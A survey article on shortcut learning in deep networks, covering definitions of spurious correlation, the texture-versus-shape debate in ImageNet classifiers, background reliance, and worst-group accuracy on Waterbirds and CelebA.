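# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in deep networks

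## What counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning systems, especially deep neural networks, to reach right answers using cues that only correlate with them. For example, a network that classifies animal photographs may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It then does well on ordinary photographs of cows but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Researchers also call this dataset bias, reliance on spurious correlations, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was actually responding to the questioners' faces.

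A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Nobody can write such a function for photographs by hand, so developers collect labelled examples, pick a family of functions with adjustable parameters, and let an algorithm adjust the parameters. A deep network is one such family: many layers of simple numerical units, each layer computing on the output of the one before. The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on the n training examples as small as possible:

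(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's answer to example i, y_i is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart they are. The loss depends only on the answer and the label, so a network that answers "cow" because of the grass has the same loss as one that gives the same answer because of the animal.

Developers normally hold back a random part of their data for testing. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and a test on the held-back part is called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). An o.o.d. test ("out of distribution") uses examples from a different distribution, such as cows photographed on beaches. Many different functions fit any finite training set, and inductive bias is whatever leads training to one of these functions rather than another. It depends on the network's architecture, the loss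 function and the optimisation procedure, among other things. One much-discussed case is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the cues that are simplest to compute.

### Stars and moons

A toy experiment by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shows the problem in its smallest form. They trained a three-layer, fully connected network on images that each contained one star or one moon. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller than the stars. Three rules therefore solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. (The location rule is not even trivial, since neither the height nor the side is enough without the other.)

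The network easily sorted new images with the same layout. When the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. A rule based on shape would still have worked, so the network had learned to use location. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned this location rule, so networks with different architectures can learn different rules from the same data.

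From this example they build a taxonomy of four nested sets of decision rules. The first contains all possible rules, including useless ones such as "star whenever any pixel is white", which labels every image a star. The second contains the rules that solve the training set, and the third contains those that also solve an i.i.d. test. The fourth contains the intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. tests. A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth, so it works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

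| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | New positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up the stored training image | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | works | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works | works |

The two right-hand columns matter as much as the nesting because each o.o.d. test exposes only the rules that fail on it. A network that counted pixels would pass the test with new positions and look as if it recognised shapes. A claim that a network works on o.o.d. data therefore covers only the o.o.d. data that somebody thought to build. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a well-defined right answer, which white noise lacks even though it is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs.

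### Three meanings of "spurious"

A core cue is a property of the input that is part of what the label means, such as the shape of a cow for the label "cow". A spurious cue, such as grass, is correlated with the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning. This correlation is called a spurious correlation, and it can weaken or reverse in other data.

Turning this into mathematics is harder than it looks. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and sets two conditions on their relation to the target y:

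- in training, z_spurious and y are dependent given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious and y are independent given z_core.

Under this definition, the spurious part adds information that the core part lacks during training, but adds none afterwards. This fits cases where the core cue is noisy, such as a distant, blurred cow that the grass helps identify. It doesn't fit the stars and moons example, where shape completely determines the label. Location can therefore add no information even in training, so the first condition fails, although the network relied entirely on location.

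Other definitions have the same problem. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, have in mind an attribute that occurs with more than one label, as when a few camels also stand on grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. The stars and moons are an example, and the looser wording above covers them because it requires only a link that can change.

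The larger difficulty is that authors use "spurious" in different senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and recorded on what grounds each objected to a correlation. Failure to generalise to unseen data came first, at 44%, then irrelevance to the task at 36%. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is the textbook one in statistics. (A paper could fall under several headings; harmfulness and unlikeness to human judgement made up the rest.)

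In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. This correlation is spurious because the phase of the moon drives both, and floodlighting a harbour would not change the tide. The correlation is still reliable, and a model could use it to make decent predictions of the tide.

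*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) instead uses stability as the test, counting a correlation as spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In its example, cows appear on green pasture in, say, 80% of the pictures from one place and in a different share elsewhere. By this standard, the correlation between the tide and the night sky is not spurious. Causal links can fail the test, however. If A causes B and B causes C, A stops predicting C once somebody sets C directly.

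The remaining sense depends on what the designer intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates it with a classifier meant to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds by the bird rather than the background. If the designer had instead wanted to sort the same images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

The example of cows and grass shows how the three criteria can disagree. Suppose a fixed camera on a farm films cows on the pasture and tractors in the concrete yard, every year. Grass does not make an animal a cow, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, though one could argue that causation runs the other way, since farmers put cows on grass because they are cows. The correlation is also very stable. Whether the designer would object to a model using the grass depends on the task. Grass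 is irrelevant to counting cows, but if the task is to record when the pasture is in use, grass is part of what the label means.

The designer's intent determines which cues are spurious, and the stability of those cues determines whether relying on them reduces accuracy. In the cow-counting job, "grass means cow" is a shortcut even while the camera stays put, because it would fail on a cow in the yard. It doesn't reduce accuracy there because no cow ever appears in the yard.

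Some of these correlations exist in the world, as with cows and pasture. Others come from data collection, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of waterbirds. In language data, the correlations are usually annotation artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label because of how people wrote or labelled the dataset. The best-studied examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If the people who write the contradictions often use "not" or "never", a model can predict the label from those words alone.

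### Ruling out other kinds of failure

A shortcut is identified by errors that match the cue. A low score on an o.o.d. test is not enough to prove one, because the new examples may simply be harder. Seeing whether errors match the cue requires a test that crosses it with the intended property. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robot policies that receive a camera image and a written instruction. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B, but the test swaps the cues. When instructed to do task A with cue B in view, a policy that follows the instruction still does task A, whereas a shortcut policy attempts task B. The paper's "shortcut rate" is the share of all o.o.d. episodes in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training, so a robot that attempts the right task but fails at it lowers the success rate without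 raising the shortcut rate.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) turn the same idea into a measure, noting that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. S_location is how often the model puts two inputs with the same shape but different locations in the same class, minus how often such pairs really belong in the same class. S_shape is the same difference for pairs with the same location but different shapes. Location is a shortcut relative to shape if S_location is smaller than S_shape, and the size of the bias is (S_shape − S_location)/2. If shape determines the true class, a network that classifies purely by location has S_location = 0 − 1 = −1 and S_shape = 1 − 0 = 1, so its bias is 1, the maximum. A network that classifies by shape has a bias of 0.

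Location and shape always indicate the same label in the stars-and-moons training set, so it contains no pairs of either kind, and the measure has to be computed on other images. The definition is also too broad to diagnose a shortcut on its own. Li and colleagues prove that whenever a core feature exists and a model is right on some inputs and wrong on others, some feature will qualify as a shortcut. The definition becomes informative only once someone has named the suspected cue.

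Overfitting is easier to distinguish from shortcut learning. An overfitted rule fits accidents of the particular training examples, in the extreme case by memorising them, and large networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels. Such a rule fails the i.i.d. test that a shortcut passes, so an i.i.d. held-out test set, the usual protection against overfitting, does not protect against shortcuts, however large it is. Researchers use the term loosely, though, and Bell and Wang found that they often describe a model that relies on spurious correlations as having overfitted.

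Adversarial examples are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether they are small-scale shortcuts. The best case that they are comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each image. ERM does not distinguish between useful features that are robust and those that are not.

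*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* shows that networks can classify images using features people don't notice. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each training image received a faint perturbation that made an existing network assign it to another class, and was then relabelled as that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. When the new classes were picked at random, a fresh network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a given class were relabelled as the same other class, so all visible evidence pointed to a wrong answer. The network trained on this version scored 43.7% on unaltered images, whereas one that had learned the visible features would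 have scored close to zero.

The faint patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so they are not an accident of one training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) uses this point to argue against dismissing them as overfitting. A rule that uses them passes the i.i.d. test but fails where a rule based on visible shape would still work, so it meets the definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues accept this "at least partly". The qualification is right, because Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the non-robust features are barely useful to networks trained by methods other than supervised classification, which suggests they are a by-product of that training method.

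Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favour an explanation of adversarial examples that requires no spurious cue. A network can represent more features than it has units, but the features then interfere with each other, and an attacker can change many of them slightly so that the interference adds up. In their toy models, which had 100 features and 20 units, vulnerability increased as the features became more crowded. They note that the field has no consensus on the cause. Some adversarial examples exploit shortcuts, but it would be a mistake to count all of them as evidence of shortcut learning.

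### Worst-group accuracy

In most real datasets, the spurious correlation is strong but not perfect. For example, a few cows stand on sand. Unlike with the stars and moons, researchers can therefore divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious cue (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on sand, camel on grass), and compute the accuracy in each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these.

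Suppose that 95% of cases are typical and the rest are atypical, and that a model gets 95% of the typical cases right but only 20% of the atypical ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9125, or 91.25%, while its worst-group accuracy is 20%. If there are two labels, random guessing would get 50% right, so the 20% suggests that the model is relying on the cue and that the atypical cases are not merely difficult. If typical and atypical cases became equally common, the same model would average 57.5%.

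Ordinary training does little about shortcuts because the atypical cases have little effect on the average. Raising accuracy on those cases from 20% to 80% would raise average accuracy by only three percentage points. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises a loss in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Ye and colleagues contrast this with the worst-group loss, which is the highest loss of any group, regardless of size.

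Computing the figure requires knowing the spurious cue and recording it for every test example, but Ye and colleagues observe that the cue is typically unknown. For example, a model can be equally accurate on cows in every landscape and still depend on a watermark that nobody thought to record.

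## Texture and shape in image classifiers

In the stars-and-moons images, location and shape always indicated the same label, so only tests on new images could show which one the network used. Shape and texture are similarly hard to separate in photographs. A photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and a large area of wrinkled grey skin, and a classifier that recognised only the skin would label most elephant pictures correctly.

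Until about 2018, the common view was that convolutional networks recognize objects by shape. In this view, the early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into whole objects such as cars. People, including children, also name objects mainly by shape. But networks could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its surface texture.

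### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common view with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used four convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet, then the standard training set for image classifiers, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

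The researchers began with 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also used 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. Few man-made objects have a distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture filled with bottles. A picture went into the experiment only if all four networks classified it correctly. Otherwise a network might have missed a cue because it couldn't recognise that cue on its own.

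The experimenters then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another while keeping the first image's large-scale layout. Given a cat and a patch of elephant skin, it produces an image in which elephant skin covers both the cat's shape and the background. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

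Ten people and the four networks then classified the images. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of their decisions, AlexNet in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. These percentages, called "shape bias", count only the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, which leaves out many responses. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test with their own ResNet-50, which named the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7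 + 48.4) = 19.5%, although it named neither on the remaining 40% of the images.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result doesn't depend on how people understood the task. A separate weakness is that an image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label. The experiment measures whether shape or texture determines the answer when the two conflict, so it does not by itself prove that the networks had learned a shortcut.

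### Training on repainted photographs

The second half of the same paper gives better evidence for a shortcut. The experimenters repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A repainted lemur roughly keeps its outline, but its surface is now brushwork unrelated to the label. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one that produced the cat-and-elephant images, so that a network could not do well on those images merely by getting used to one kind of processing. After training on the repainted set, ResNet-50's decisions matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

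These images do have right answers, and the two networks performed very differently on each other's data. Geirhos and colleagues report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The ordinary network scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs but only 16.4% on repainted ones. The network trained on repainted images scored 79.0% on repainted images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which were not part of this training. So enough shape survives the repainting to identify most objects, but the ordinary network could not use it, which fits the definition of a shortcut.

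One possible explanation lies in ImageNet itself, and the experimenters checked it with BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge modified to use only small square patches of an image, without relating distant parts. The largest version uses patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a standard 224 × 224 image.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet |
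|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unrestricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Each network was tested on the kind of images it had trained on. Patches of 9 × 9 pixels are too small to show much of any object, but networks limited to them reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, where five random guesses would score 0.5%. Training lowers the average error, and local patches are enough to remove most of it on ImageNet, so there is little pressure to learn how the parts of an object fit together. The same restriction severely reduces accuracy on the repainted set.

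However, the BagNet figures concern *local* information, which includes more than texture. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels can hold an eye or part of a wheel, and it is debatable whether those are textures. The later dispute depends largely on this ambiguity.

Geirhos and colleagues also credited shape with making networks more robust to noise, fog and similar image damage, but their own results make the link less clear. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on repainted images had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary images did best, at 69.3. The variety of the training images may have helped as much as any shift towards shape.

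### How much texture the test images contain

Style transfer spreads the texture over the entire image, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, asked how much of the result came from this imbalance. A standard ResNet-50 classified the original conflict images by shape in 21.4% of its decisions. When Wolff and Wolff painted the background white, leaving the texture only on the object, this rose to 66.3%, and when they also shrank the object to half its size, it rose to 87.7%. Shrinking favours shape because the textured area falls with the square of the object's size, while the length of its outline falls only in proportion to size.

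A white background also makes the object's outline unusually sharp, so masking strengthens the shape cue as well as removing texture. But with a landscape as the background, the network still classified by shape in 55.2% of its decisions, so the sharper outline can't explain the whole change.

Wolff and Wolff found the same pattern in small networks trained from scratch on synthetic images. Each image combined two simple features, such as a coloured disc, a triangle or a wavy pattern. The networks favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking. When size was controlled, the networks showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

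A shape bias of 22% therefore depends on both the network and the particular set of images, and it does not mean that ResNet-50 is "78% texture". The gap between networks and people is harder to attribute to the images, because the people saw the same textured backgrounds and chose the shape almost every time.

### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the texture account most directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They too object to the textured backgrounds. They add that the texture images contain colour and bits of outline as well as texture (a texture made of chairs contains pieces of chair), and that the icons on the human response screen showed silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape. Their more basic objection is that when cues conflict, a cue can determine the network's answer because it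 is conspicuous, even if the network would perform well without it.

Their alternative is to remove one cue at a time and measure the remaining accuracy. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. The fourth alteration, removing colour, had little effect. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The figures below show accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

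| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. Modern training here means a longer schedule and much heavier data augmentation (randomly altering the training images).

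The 27.6% figure is a problem for the view that the network uses only texture. Each piece in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling leaves the surface inside it unchanged. Shuffling should therefore hardly have affected a network that relied only on fur and skin.

The comparison with 79.5% is less secure because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that, on their scales, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

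The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same from place to place, and explicitly allowed it to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a wall of bottles. Burgert and colleagues restrict texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the parts of an object as shape, so they would class each bottle as local shape. Both groups could accept that the networks of 2018 relied heavily on local information. They still disagree about whether the useful local information lies in fine surface detail or in edges and parts, and an uneven pair of treatments can't show which.

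#### Shuffled pictures as a test

Shuffled photographs are out of distribution because they contain a grid of sharp seams that ordinary photographs lack, and a network might fail because of the seams. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams onto an unshuffled image. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. About half of the loss therefore appeared with every piece still in place. The seams interrupt some contours, so not all of this half is an artefact, but the 27.6% surely overstates the dependence on local shape somewhat.

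The benefit of modern training is also uncertain because of the seams. CutMix, a common augmentation, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which exposes networks to many straight seams during training. Of the eight convolutional networks in the study, the four trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 65% of their accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with between 22% and 42% for the four trained without it. The networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between augmentations and test images may have affected their results.

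A different way of shuffling gives the opposite result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) divided each image into 32 irregular cells, on average about as large as the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid, and filled each cell with a random part of the same image. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces by letting colours diffuse along edges but hardly across them. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, classified 85% of the shuffled images correctly but only 33% of the smoothed ones. These results suggest that it relies on texture far more than shape.

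Heinert and colleagues also found that their measure ranks networks in nearly the same order as the cue-conflict test, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they compared several shuffling methods and chose the one that agreed best. With square patches in an 8 × 8 grid, the correlation was 0.27. The raw accuracies don't depend on that choice of measure, and they conflict with the results of the bilateral filter and the square grid. No suppression experiment so far has produced a figure for "reliance on texture" that stays consistent when the suppression method changes.

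#### Which photographs went in

Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Such pictures probably contain every cue the network uses, so it can still classify them when one is removed. When they repeated the test on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more than it appeared to in the hand-picked set, but still less than local shape, whose removal lowered accuracy more in 88% of the classes. Surface detail may also matter more for telling 1,000 classes apart than for telling 16 apart, because the distinctions are finer. The cue-conflict experiment was selective too, as it used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

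All these tests use altered images. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure the role of texture in unaltered photographs. They showed a network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it named for each. They then matched each ordinary photograph to the texture that drew the most similar response from the network. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture for their class and photographs with a different one. Over 90% of the natural images that networks confidently misclassified had a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

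The method behind these numbers is close to circular. If a network mistakes a lizard for a honeycomb, its response to the photograph resembles its response to whatever texture it associates with honeycombs, so the method assigns the photograph that texture almost by definition. As a check, Hoak and colleagues asked people to pick the texture from four options. The participants' choices matched the method's in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Some of the effect is probably real, but its size is unknown.

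### Is convolution to blame?

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the texture bias of convolutional networks was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the same architecture's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which counts against the view that texture bias is built into convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues refute that view, but it is a stronger claim than the original paper made. It still appeared as recently as 2026, when *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, by Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, described the texture bias of these networks as "inherent to their convolutional architecture".

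To find the cause of texture bias, Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, using the shape as the label in some runs and the texture in others. The cleanest test used large letters made up of small copies of a different letter, because the two tasks are equally solvable in principle on these images. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

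Random cropping during training contributes to texture bias. Standard training on ImageNet cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog photograph may contain only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "dog". When Hermann and colleagues used the central part of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

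Other changes to the training images added to this effect. With random crops alone, the figure was 19.5%. Distorting the colours, blurring the images and adding noise raised it to 36.1%, and requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%. Applying the distortions to more of the images brought it to 55.2%, and training three times as long brought it to 62.2%. None of these changes involved paintings. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

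Replacing convolution with local attention, an operation that weighs nearby positions by their content, barely changed shape bias. A ResNet-50 with every convolutional layer replaced in this way had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. The spread from VGG-16 to AlexNet in the original experiment suggests that architecture matters, but its effects were much smaller than those of augmentation.

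An ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 also computes a good deal of information about shape that its answers do not reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of one of the network's late layers. The classifier identified the shape category of the conflict images 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Accuracy for shape dropped in the step just before the network's output.

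The claim about the networks of 2018 holds in a narrower form. Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually named the texture in images where people named the shape. Later groups measured shape biases of 19.5% and 21.4% for ResNet-50 and 18.1% for ResNet-101 on such images. These networks also relied on local detail much more than people do, and the results of Burgert and colleagues support the older work on this point. How much of that detail counts as texture is unresolved. Convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture, because changing only the training images reverses the preference. The bias is not specific to ImageNet either, since Geirhos and colleagues found a similar one in a network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection.

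The cues a network relies on also depend on the subject matter of its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on medical images and on satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, and the satellite networks more on texture. This makes sense because texture is arguably a core cue for satellite classes such as farmland and residential areas.

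Texture can also be a core cue in ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds. Breeds with similar outlines differ in their coats, so using the coat to tell them apart is not a shortcut. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose filters had been spread out to cover wider areas, retraining only the last layer of each. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%.

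## Backgrounds, hospital marks and other context in images

Unlike texture and shape, some cues lie outside the object, such as the landscape behind an animal or the metal marker that a technician places beside a patient's chest. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-tagging service a photograph of cows on a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

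### Animals at new camera sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes between pictures, and each site has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the site can use it as a clue to the animal.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. When they cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%.

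Cropping removes most of the scenery, yet the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. The remaining background could be a cause, but so could lighting, camera type and viewing angle, which also differ between sites, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It also doesn't test whether the wrong labels were species that were common in similar-looking places. The result is strong evidence of poor generalisation but only indirect evidence of a shortcut.

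Using all the training images instead of a quarter of them, with the same sites, raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Detecting animals without identifying their species worked almost as well at new sites as at familiar ones, with scores of about 71 and 77 out of 100. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a small set of local images.

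### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one test set, each object's new background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second, it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the same kind of rough edges from cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from the background's connection to the class.

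| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The misleading backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the nine classes by 14.3 percentage points. A direct comparison with the original photographs would have shown a drop of 20.7 points, because it would have included the loss caused by pasting.

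The same architecture trained on all of ImageNet lost only 6.0 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by just 2.3 points, and training on sixteen times as many images left it almost unchanged.

Training on objects with random backgrounds was far more effective. It raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points over a network trained on the original photographs, though it lowered accuracy on the originals. The ordinary network had therefore missed many objects that could be identified without their usual backgrounds, which is good evidence of a shortcut.

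Two other figures from the paper describe worst cases. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network name the background's class. The single most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, but most insect backgrounds had this effect much less often.

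They also report that the network needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object had a random background. A random background can push the network toward a wrong class as well as remove useful information, so the 35% probably overstates the need. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pastes objects onto plain black, plain white or random noise as a control. These backgrounds carry no information about the class, but they look unlike ordinary photographs.

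### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on shortcuts uses two test sets from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The paper used them to compare empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with a method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from a collection of bird photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise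 be too small to measure. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set.

The other task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious cue is gender as recorded in the dataset. Few of the men in the photographs are blond, so the researchers did not need to create the correlation by pasting images together.

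| | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Rarest group | 56 waterbirds on land | 1,387 blond men |
| Average accuracy, standard ERM | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, standard ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy, ERM with a strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy, ERM stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |

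Under standard ERM, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but they did not generalize well to new images of waterbirds on land. The strong penalty and early stopping both kept the networks from fitting every training image, and accuracy on the worst group fell. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 95.8%. ERM therefore has no single score on Waterbirds, and a new method can look much better or worse depending on which version of ERM it is compared with.

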